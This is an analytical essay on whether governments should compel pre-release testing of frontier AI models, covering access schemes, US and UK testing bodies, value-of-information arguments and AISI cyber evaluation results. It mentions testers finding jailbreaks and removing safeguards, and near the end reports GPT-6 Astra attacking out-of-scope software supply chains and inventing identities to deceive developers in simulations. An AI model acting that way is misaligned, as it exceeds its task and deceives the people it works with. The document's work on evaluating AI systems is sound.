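# Situational awareness for governments as a reason to compel frontier AI testing

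## What pre-release government testing is and what officials learn from it

In pre-release government testing, government specialists examine a new artificial intelligence model before its developer offers it to customers or the public. The United Kingdom set up a body to do this in 2023, and the United States also has one. The testers try to find out what the model can do, especially whether it could help someone cause serious harm, such as by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. American developers take part by agreement because no federal law requires them to, but some members of Congress want to make testing mandatory.

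The models in question are frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. The label moves as the technology does, and a model can lose it within months. One argument for compulsory testing rests entirely on what officials would come to know about such models. The usual term for that knowledge is situational awareness: a government's timely and accurate grasp of what frontier models can do and what they will soon be able to do. (AI researchers also use the phrase for a model's awareness of its own circumstances, which is a separate subject.)

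### What happens in a test

A capability evaluation is a structured attempt to measure what a model can do. The tester sets tasks with checkable outcomes, such as finding a flaw in a program and writing code that exploits it. The tester then records how often the model succeeds and how much help it had.

The result of a test depends heavily on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through better prompts, tools and repeated attempts. Suppose a model completes a certain intrusion task in one attempt out of ten. A tester who runs the task once has a 90% chance of recording a failure. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, in ten attempts and above 99% in fifty. An attacker who can easily retry cares about the last figure. A tester with two days and a tester with a month can therefore reach quite different conclusions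 about the same model. A failure is also less conclusive than a success, because a better prompt might have worked.

The version of the model that testers receive matters as much as how long they have it. A commercial model comes with safeguards. Its developer has trained it to refuse certain requests and may also filter its inputs and outputs. If a tester asks for a working exploit and the model refuses, the tester learns something about the safeguards but almost nothing about whether the model could write one. Developers therefore frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of the American testing centre.

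Testers can also attack the safeguards. The developer Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had the US government, the British institute, several private organisations and its own staff spend thousands of hours in total trying to break the model's protections before its launch in 2026. Officials planning ahead can use tests of a stripped model to get some idea of what people could do if the safeguards failed, if a thief copied the model, or if another developer released an equally capable one without protections. Testing the safeguards gives them an idea of how hard it is to get that far today.

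Testing shows which tasks one model completed at one date, under what conditions, and how it compares with its predecessors. These findings have two main uses: the developer can fix problems before release, and officials can learn what is coming. NIST lists both among the aims of its agreements, describing the first as "voluntary product improvements." The argument from situational awareness relies only on the second.

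### The aim to "minimise surprise"

The British government put the informational purpose first when it created the AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), presented to Parliament that November, gave the new body the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". The minister's foreword called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment". The comparison fits that mission because Sputnik shocked the West, where hardly anyone had expected it so soon.

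The paper set out four areas for the institute's early evaluations. The institute would test for dual-use capabilities, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, such as help with cybercrime or with chemical and biological science. It would study AI's effects on society, including bias and harm to democracy. It would also test the security of the systems and their safeguards, and look for abilities that might lead to loss of control, such as a system deceiving human overseers or copying itself without permission.

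The paper gave two reasons for a government to do this testing itself. First, most evaluations of the strongest systems were taking place inside the companies that built them, where outsiders could not verify the results. Second, tests that bear on national security need very sensitive knowledge, which the government believed only governments could provide. The second reason seems more durable. A private laboratory can check whether a model writes good code, but it will struggle to judge whether a model's advice on a pathogen comes close to something that states keep secret.

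According to the paper, the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". It would not certify any system as safe, and it would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". Its information-sharing channels would be voluntary. The government hoped that evaluations would lead to better-informed decisions by governments and companies and serve as an "early warning system for some of the most concerning risks", but conceded that they might fail to find the limits of a model's capabilities. Unlike a medicines regulator, which can refuse to approve a drug, AISI had no power at its founding to block a release, so its warnings could only do good if others acted on them.

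### Four ways to arrange access

Public debate about "testing" tends to conflate several schemes. They differ in whether the developer must hand over the model and whether the government can delay its release.

| Arrangement | Must the developer give access? | Can the government hold up release? | Position in US federal law, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | No | No | In operation |
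| Access-only mandate | Yes | No | None in force |
| Access with power to delay | Yes | Yes, if officials act | None in force; a bill is before the House |
| Licence | Yes | Yes, until officials approve | None in force for the release of models |

If officials do nothing, a developer can release its model under a power to delay but not under a licence. The American AI Security Act, a bill described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, combines the two. A developer would generally have to carry out the National Security Agency's recommendations before releasing a model, but could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline.

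An access-only mandate, the least familiar of the four, requires a company to show the government a model but gives the government no power over its release. The nearest American precedent is President Biden's 2023 executive order. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026) reports that the order invoked the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence, to make companies share safety test results before release if their systems crossed a capability threshold. President Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The duty the article describes was to share a company's own results, which is much less than letting officials run their own tests.

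Several bipartisan proposals in Congress would require evaluations before deployment, but none had become law by the end of November 2026, according to a summary of lawyer Jonathan Tam's work in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Some states have enacted other requirements. California makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. As Tam describes them, neither state's rules require developers to submit unreleased models for government testing.

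### The American testing centre and its five agreements

The American counterpart of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. After President Trump told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026), it officially became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026. The agreements with developers carry the name CAISI.

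Five companies have signed these agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated their terms to fit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's announcement that day, CAISI evaluates models before they are public, continues to assess them after deployment, and does research with the companies. Evaluators from elsewhere in government may take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, regularly gives feedback. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

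By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. NIST's wording covers assessments made before or after deployment, and the announcement doesn't break down the total, so it doesn't show how often officials had access to a model before release or for how long.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's current description of its work, keeps the voluntary agreements and gives the centre the lead on unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also has the centre assess foreign systems. One example is GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 and that anyone can download and run. The five agreements don't give officials access to a model like that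 before its release.

The centre's modest resources also limit what it can learn. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026). At that point it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Other parts of government show signs of growing confidence. In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former federal official said that when the intelligence community and others examined models earlier, the companies did "a lot of hand holding" and explained what they expected a model to do. By May 2026, the official said, agencies felt ready to test models on their own.

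### Executive Order 14409

Officials wrote that confidence into an executive order after disputes over its terms. The Trump administration had taken a largely hands-off approach to AI until Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model that the company said could exploit software vulnerabilities at an unprecedented pace. Officials then drafted a voluntary scheme for early access, and the main dispute was over how long before launch the government should get a model. One version allowed up to 90 days, while some of the companies preferred a shorter period such as 14 days, according to sources cited in *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026). Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* describes the draft that reached the press in May, which included the 90-day period.

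Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was to begin, when some executives were already flying to Washington, according to Lawfare. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, had called him that morning and reportedly passed on worries from parts of the industry. Trump told reporters that the order might hinder America's lead over China. Axios's *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) also reports a more practical problem, described by a source: it was unclear whether a company that had shared a model with Washington for up to 90 days could meanwhile share it with allied countries that wanted to run their own safety tests.

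Trump signed the executive order on 2 June, after senior aides persuaded him that the government could not put off a framework indefinitely. The period was now 30 days, and little else of substance had changed, according to *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The process includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and the defence of secret networks, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model in development meets the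 threshold, give the government access to a covered model, and work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early to secure critical infrastructure.

The access lasts for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to those other trusted partners. Press accounts, including *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, often gave the period as 30 days before public release, but the two release dates could be far apart. If a developer gives officials a model on 1 March, trusted partners on 31 March and the public on 30 April, the government gets it 30 days before the partners and 60 days before everyone else. Because the text says "up to" 30 days, a developer that offered only three would still meet its terms.

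The order's threshold covers only cyber capability, so a model that gave dangerous help with pathogens but was unremarkable at hacking would fall outside it, and officials would have to rely on CAISI's agreements to see it early. The Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency) are in charge of the scheme, while Commerce, the department that houses CAISI, is only consulted, as is the White House. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, interprets the order as continuing the federal practice of voluntary evaluation while shifting the focus from AI safety towards security against threats such as cyberattacks. The details of the framework are harder to judge because the administration finalised it in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework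 for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but this limit applies only to that section, and the government has other laws it can use. On 12 June, ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Anthropic understood the concern to be a method of getting round Fable's safeguards, though it said the government's letter gave no specifics. The company, which is an interested party,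 also said the technique it had seen found only minor, known flaws that other public models could find too. The US government had helped test those safeguards in the weeks before launch, but whatever it learned did not prevent it from being surprised later.

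## The argument that early access is valuable even if no release changes

Suppose a developer has promised its customers a new model on 1 March and will release it that day, unchanged, whatever testing finds. It gives government testers access on 1 February, and a week later they discover that the model can break into the control software that many water companies use to run their treatment plants. Was the test worth doing, even though the release will go ahead as planned?

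The testing did not change the product, and this example assumes that it couldn't. But for three weeks the officials will know something that most potential attackers probably don't. They can tell the maker of the control software, which can start work on a patch, and they can advise water companies to take the affected equipment off the internet. If that happens, fewer plants will be open to attack on 1 March. If the officials only write a report and file it, the testing will make no difference to what happens that day.

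The fixed release date is artificial, but officials couldn't move a real one under an access-only law either, so its backers can't count on a delay or a redesign and must base their case on what officials do with the knowledge. The case for the American AI Security Act, now before the House, depends less on this argument. The bill would give the National Security Agency 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible 30 more, MeriTalk reports, and much of its benefit would presumably come from requiring developers to act on the agency's recommendations.

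### Six premises

For the argument to support compulsion, six things have to be true:

1. Testing tells officials something they would not otherwise know.
2. They learn it early enough to use it.
3. Some action open to them in that time reduces harm.
4. They take that action.
5. Compulsion secures access that voluntary agreements would not.
6. The benefit exceeds the cost.

The water example could go wrong in several ways. The testers might find only what the developer was about to publish in its own safety report. They might find the weakness on 27 February. The firm that wrote the control software might have gone out of business, leaving nobody to patch it. Or the finding might reach an agency that has never dealt with a water company and doesn't know whom to call. If each of the first four premises independently had an 80% chance of holding for a given model, all four would hold about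 41% of the time.

Even if all four hold, the case for a law is incomplete, because the government may be able to get the same access by asking. Five developers have already signed agreements with the American testing centre. But voluntary access can fail. Anthropic had let the British institute test its earlier models but declined to let it test Mythos 5.1 before the model's launch on 1 September 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A law also has drawbacks, which its benefit must outweigh.

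The premises can also hold in one field but not in another. For example, three weeks may be enough time to patch a program but far too little to develop a vaccine.

### Where the argument came from

The idea that governments should monitor AI so they can prepare is older than ChatGPT. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, then at the University of Cambridge and Anthropic respectively, pointed out that governments used regular statistics to manage the economy and plan roads, but learned about AI by convening experts, which was too slow and haphazard. They wanted governments to continually measure what AI systems could do. A government that noticed a spike in progress on AI for cyberoffence, for example, might put more money into cyberdefence. As in the argument for access-only testing, the benefit comes from the government's own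 response and doesn't require researchers to stop or change anything.

Without such monitoring, they predicted, new deployments would surprise policymakers and lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". But they did not ask for early access, let alone compulsory access. In a footnote, they ruled out privileged access to companies' internal work and said governments would analyse what was commercially available, expecting no more information than an ordinary customer. They also recognised that a government might set up a measurement body that "doesn't quite connect to the right parts of government", so they proposed starting with small projects that answered a clear policy need and had a known audience among officials.

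A proposal from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, introduced compulsion. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) complained that policymakers knew only what companies chose to tell them. They wanted a law requiring developers of models around or above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, to report each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities confidentially to a government registry. Using an unregistered model would be illegal. Registration "would not necessarily entail any other substantive requirements at this point", so a developer could release any model it had disclosed honestly.

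This is close to an access-only mandate, with the large difference that the model would stay with the developer and officials would have to rely on the company's account of what it could do. Hadfield and colleagues also called registration a "foundational step" towards licensing where policymakers saw a need for it, which gives opponents of licensing some reason to distrust the milder scheme. The follow-up report, *AI Model Registries* (2024), by McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, including Hadfield, would require developers to report qualifying models before public deployment.

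*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal that drew on interviews with 66 experts, gives the fullest account of what officials might do with early knowledge. It borrows from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program often tells the maker privately, so that the maker can fix it before the public hears. Under the proposal, whoever found a dangerous AI capability would report it to a coordinator, ideally inside the US government, who would pass serious reports to "defenders" such as agencies and DNA synthesis companies. The aim was to give them "maximal time to respond".

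The proposal accepts that reporting is valuable only if it leads to action, and it lists possible actions. Officials could check whether the electricity grid's computers need hardening, ask DNA synthesis companies to screen orders more carefully, have intelligence agencies watch for foreign interest in the capability, or warn allies. It recommends stronger reporting duties for developers and funding for the government to take part in evaluations. It also quotes Jack Clark, who by then had practical experience of pre-release testing at Anthropic and called it "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

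In one hypothetical case, a developer discovers partway through training that its model is far better than its predecessors at breaking into critical infrastructure, and reports this. The federal cybersecurity agency verifies the finding, and other agencies then work with the developer, using the model to find weaknesses so that they can be patched. A year later a hostile state builds a model of similar ability and attacks, but achieves little. The case explains clearly how early access could help, but it is not evidence that it would. It also assumes easier conditions for officials than the water example, in which the release is fixed. They have a year before the enemy catches up, and the developer adds its own protections before deployment, whereas in the water example they have three weeks and the product is unmodified.

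### What information is worth

In decision theory, information has practical value when it could change what you do. Checking the forecast before a walk is useful if a bad forecast would make you take an umbrella. If you would take the umbrella anyway, or don't own one, the forecast may satisfy your curiosity but won't help you stay dry. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew 2024) traces the idea to a 1931 paper by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey had already worked it out in unpublished notes, and philosophers now usually credit I. J. Good, who gave a short proof in 1967.

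Good's theorem compares two ways of choosing. Let A stand for an act, K for a way the world might be, e for a possible test result, and U for how good the outcome is. Someone who decides now can expect

max over A of Σ_K Pr(K) × U(A, K).

Someone who tests first can expect

Σ_e [max over A of Σ_K Pr(e | K) × Pr(K) × U(A, K)].

The second formula has the maximum inside the sum over results because someone who tests first can choose a different act for each result. Someone who decides now must choose one act without knowing the result. The person who tests can still choose that same act every time, so free information never lowers the expected outcome. It raises the expected outcome only if some result might change the choice.

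Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that the model can break into the water plants. If it can and nobody prepares, the damage will be $200m. A crash patching programme would cost $30m and prevent all of it. Without a test, the officials should wait, because the expected damage is only $20m. With a free and perfect test, they would run the programme only if the model can break in, at an expected cost of $3m, so the test is worth $17m.

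If the programme cost $15m, officials should run it even without a test. The test would still be worth $13.5m, because nine times out of ten it would let them cancel the programme. A reassuring result can therefore save money too, although officials can seldom trust a real one completely. If the programme cost $250m, more than the damage itself, no result would make it worth running, so the test would be worth nothing.

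The theorem depends on assumptions that Skyrms sets out in *The Value of Knowledge*. One is that the person will act sensibly on the result. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who learns the truth and then chooses the worst option available. Governments are more often slow than self-defeating, but a finding is still wasted if nobody uses it. Another assumption is that the test doesn't change the situation. Skyrms gives the example of a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. A government test could also do damage if a thief copied the model from the testers' computers.

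Good's theorem also assumes exact probabilities, and officials will rarely have one as exact as 10%. The result does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs, at least under the existing decision theories that *Can free evidence be bad?* considers plausible.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, go further and argue that the theorem may be false. They replace "look before you leap" with the advice to make your act depend on the answer to a question, and to look first only when looking is a way to do that. This suggests that a government should decide before a test what it would do in response to each result. The test has little practical purpose if nobody can name a result that would change anything the government does.

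### A rough formula

The same reasoning gives a simple estimate of what a test is worth when the developer's plans are fixed:

V = p × q × B − C

Here p is the chance that testing reveals something new, and q is the chance that officials act on it. B is the harm they avert by starting earlier, minus the cost of the response. It depends heavily on how many days of warning they get. C is the cost of access, including testers' salaries and the risk of a leak. In the first water example, p was 0.1, q was 1, B was $170m ($200m of damage minus the $30m programme) and C was zero, which gives the same $17m.

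In practice, officials sometimes fail to act, and access is never free. In another invented example, p = 0.2, q = 0.5, B = $500m and C = $10m, so the expected benefit is $50m and V is $40m. If q falls to 0.05, the benefit falls to $5m and V to −$5m, even though the testing is just as good. The break-even point is q = 0.1, which means the government has to act on at least one new finding in ten for access to be worth its cost. If it never acts, better testing can't make V positive.

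A mandate is harder to justify, because a law deserves credit only for access that voluntary agreements would not have brought. Suppose developers would have volunteered the same access in four cases out of five. The law then adds a fifth of the $50m, or $10m, and at a cost of $10m per model it would only break even. Someone can therefore consistently believe that government testing is worth far more than it costs but that making it compulsory is not worthwhile.

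All four quantities are hard to estimate, and B is probably the hardest. An average of $500m could mean that every warning acted upon saves about that much, or that one in a hundred saves $50bn and the rest save nothing. In the second case, a testing programme could run for years without saving anything, and nobody could tell from its record whether it was worth the money or useless.

The formula also treats each test as a separate event, but knowledge accumulates across tests. Pettigrew notes that people often change their minds as evidence builds up, even when no single piece would have persuaded them. Ten evaluations might persuade a minister to fund a programme that none of them would have justified alone. Whittlestone and Clark likewise thought that the expertise governments gained from monitoring might matter more than its direct results. Both points are fair, but they could be used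 to justify almost any test, so anyone relying on them still has to say which later decisions the accumulated knowledge should improve.

### Two hard cases

In the water plant example, early access would lose most of its benefit if the officials who learn of the weakness could tell nobody outside their own agency. Such a restriction is plausible, because the process for measuring cyber capabilities under Executive Order 14409 is classified and companies want their secrets kept. The agency could still protect its own computers, but the water companies can't fix a problem they don't know about.

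Some secrecy helps. According to *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, defenders can get ahead only if attackers either don't know that the capability exists or can't get hold of a system that has it. With the release fixed for 1 March, attackers may be able to get hold of one that day. Keeping the capability secret until then gives defenders time to prepare, but they can't use that time if nobody is allowed to tell them. It is sensible to tell the people who can act, in an order that makes leaks less likely, and often without telling them everything. A water company can follow an instruction to update its software by Friday without knowing which AI model prompted it. In the formula, q is therefore the chance that the news reaches somebody who is able to act and does, not just the chance that the first official who reads the report is willing to act.

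In the other case, there is no defence against the danger. For example, the model might be able to guide a novice through making a disease for which no treatment exists or could be developed soon. If nobody can use the warning to reduce the harm, B is zero and the government has paid C only to learn of the danger earlier.

Early access may still give governments a chance to influence later models. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* says that where defences are impossible, early knowledge gives time to limit how far a capability develops or spreads. Barnett (2026) makes this his main concern in *The Closing Window*. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep open the option of restraining AI development altogether. They need to know when restraint is due, so he recommends requiring developers to report their models' capabilities. Otherwise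 a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model "without government officials even knowing it existed".

This keeps some of the value, but Barnett's analysis also shows the limits of access without the power to act. He rates releasing such a model as almost impossible to reverse. If a developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can copy them, and running a model takes far less hardware than training one. Officials who learned on 8 February that a model like that was coming on 1 March could do little except prepare to restrict its successors. If the model ran only on the developer's own servers, they might do more, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5. But that power came from other law, and an access-only mandate wouldn't provide it. Anyone who worries mostly about dangers with no defence has good reason to want a power to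 delay releases.

### Why assume that the developer changes nothing?

One objection is that there is little reason to judge testing on the assumption that developers will ignore the results, since they do fix faults that testers find. Whittlestone and Clark give the example of the Gender Shades project, which reported in 2018 that commercial facial analysis systems from IBM, Microsoft and others performed unevenly across genders and skin types. IBM responded by updating its systems to reduce the bias. Companies that invite the government to test a model before launch presumably also expect to learn something useful.

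The argument assumes that no release changes only to test whether helping governments prepare is enough to justify a mandate. If it is, any fixes make the case stronger. It is hard to say how many fixes an access-only mandate would produce. Gender Shades examined products already on sale and published the results, so IBM's reputation was at stake. A confidential report three weeks before a launch puts less pressure on a company, which may also have more to lose by changing its plans.

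The two benefits overlap, so supporters of testing shouldn't count both in full. In the first water example, a complete fix by the developer would avert all $200m of damage from this model. The $170m that officials could have saved by preparing isn't an additional saving, and if they have already paid for the patching programme, some of its $30m cost will look like waste. The patching would still have some value, because the fix applies to one company's model and another developer may soon release an equally capable one without it. Patched software protects a treatment plant from that attack whichever model the attacker uses.

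## Whether testing reveals capability jumps that officials would otherwise miss

Officials can learn a good deal about AI and hacking without special access to any model. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten professional security experts. Lyptus estimated that AI's offensive cyber capability had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Developers also publish claims about their own models. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said this was its first model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, as Gooding reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Private firms check some of these claims. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6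 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 14% of the easy challenges and 17% of the hard ones.

The argument's first premise is that testing tells officials something they would not otherwise know, so tests must reveal more than the public record does. If models improved at a steady rate, officials could predict their capabilities by extending the existing trend. Testing is most useful when there is a capability jump, meaning a gain in what models can do that is larger or earlier than that trend predicted. AISI's published information about its cyber tests shows at least one such jump.

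### AISI's estimates of the pace

AISI gives every task in its "narrow cyber suite" an estimate of how long a human expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert judgement for the rest. A typical task asks the model to find and exploit a weakness in a single self-contained system. From a model's successes and failures, AISI works out its time horizon, which here means the length of task that the model would complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, the answer was 16 minutes, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

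AISI then fits an exponential curve through the best models of each period. If the horizon is H₀ at the start and doubles every d months, after t months it is

H₀ × 2^(t/d).

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Over two years, the horizon would grow eightfold at the first rate and about 34-fold at the second. The calculation used few models, but leaving out any one of them still gave a February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

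Then Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat both trends by a wide margin. The suite has six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them.

A rough projection that starts from Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon and doubles every 4.7 months gives about 40 minutes by April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Sonnet 4.5 may have sat below the fitted curve, and six tasks are too few for a firm estimate. But correcting for these problems would probably not close the gap of more than tenfold between the projection and the measured result. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a faster trend.

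Officials could probably have learned of the earlier speed-up without testing anything themselves. Lyptus's figure of 5.7 months was fairly close to AISI's, and AISI derived a doubling time of 4.2 months from results published by METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons in software engineering. But no trend line could have shown the break in April, so somebody had to run the new models on hard tasks.

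### The 32-step network attack

The tasks in the narrow suite mostly test one skill at a time, but a real intruder has to combine many. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a company network. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours.

The model starts with access to the network and standard hacking tools, and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. To do this, it must map the network, exploit weaknesses, steal credentials, move from one machine to another and reverse-engineer software. The steps fall into nine milestones, so testers can give partial credit for an incomplete attack (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that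 a model reads and writes.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic.

AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished in 3. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

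The two counts for The Last Ones don't prove that the newer version was better, because each comes from only ten attempts. At the 95% confidence level, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence, since the earlier version had never finished it.

Both ranges are also easier to attack than a well-run company network, because nobody is watching for intruders, much of the usual defensive software is missing, and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had network access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

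### What this added to Anthropic's announcement

Anthropic described Mythos Preview's hacking ability when it announced the model on 7 April. AISI's later post added independent confirmation and a comparison with other models. Officials may have learned of this ability earlier, if AISI shared its results with them before the announcement.

AISI's confirmation was valuable because a company might exaggerate its model's capabilities to impress customers or investors. AISI had no such motive, and its results made it much less plausible that the company had exaggerated. AISI also reported where the model fell short, including the initial failure on Cooling Tower.

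Testers can usually confirm a developer's claims just as well after release. They still need a version without safeguards, because the public one may refuse most of their requests. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of attempts to extract forbidden cyber help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests. But the developer could supply the version without safeguards a week after launch.

Mythos Preview was an exception because Anthropic had not put it on general sale. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* still described it as unreleased when GPT-5.5 came out. Officials who wanted to check a model like that needed Anthropic's permission, because it might never be launched.

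Sometimes a later test is better. Before GPT-5.5's release, AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round the model's safeguards. According to Transformer, OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration. A test after launch could have examined the safeguards that customers were getting. Early tests can also miss later gains in ability. Officials who relied on the first result for Mythos Preview would have underestimated the improved version.

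Officials also don't need early access to compare models from different developers. Companies choose their own tests and settings, which makes their announcements hard to compare, but AISI tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the same range. It concluded that the recent gains were not limited to one model family, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It also saw hacking ability emerging as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, The Decoder reports. This may have been the most useful thing officials learned that spring, because it meant that restricting one company's model would not contain the danger for long. They would have learned the same thing from tests run shortly after GPT-5.5's launch.

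The same method works on models from companies that have no agreement with either government, since testers don't need a developer's permission once it publishes a model for anyone to download. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured a Chinese model's ability to write exploits on the same scale as its rivals', and AISI reported that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models.

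For closed models, the comparison has gaps wherever a developer doesn't take part. AISI missed Mythos 5.1 and may also have missed three models that Anthropic and OpenAI launched on 22 September. The White House had asked both companies to withhold those models from AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report that ITPro cites. But AISI could fill most such gaps after launch if the companies then cooperated.

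### What officials knew, and when

The remaining gain is earlier knowledge, the only one that by definition requires access before release. The public record gives some idea of how much earlier AISI knew things. The dates below come from AISI's posts; DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which made the eight-month estimate public; and Constantin's (2026) *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

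| Finding | When AISI had it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber time horizon doubles every 8 months | November 2025 | December 2025 |
| Cyber time horizon doubles every 4.7 months | February 2026 | May 2026 |
| Mythos Preview completes the 32-step attack | Some time before AISI's April post | April 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra makes unsanctioned attacks in simulations | Some time before 28 September 2026 | 28 September 2026 |
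| GPT-6.2 Astra solves Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range | From tests on 10–13 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 |

AISI knew before the public did every time, once by about three months. But by this measure, any institute that is slow to publish will look well informed. The argument about early access depends on whether officials knew before the model's release, which can be hard to establish, as it was with GPT-6 Astra.

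OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. AISI had tested the model before its public release, as its director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, according to ITPro. AISI published worrying findings 25 days after the rollout began. In simulations, the model completed supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. The targets were outside the scope of the task, and the model invented identities to deceive developers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). A score on a hacking benchmark would not have revealed this behaviour, because the model did it without being asked.

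Neither the letter nor the press coverage of the findings shows what AISI told ministers or the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on cyber defence, before 3 September. AISI may have warned them privately in August, or it may have needed most of September to read the transcripts and work out what the model had been doing. In the second case, early access to the model did not give AISI early knowledge of this behaviour. Some of the news was probably public before 28 September, since Gooding's article on the release described attempted supply-chain attacks in independent tests.

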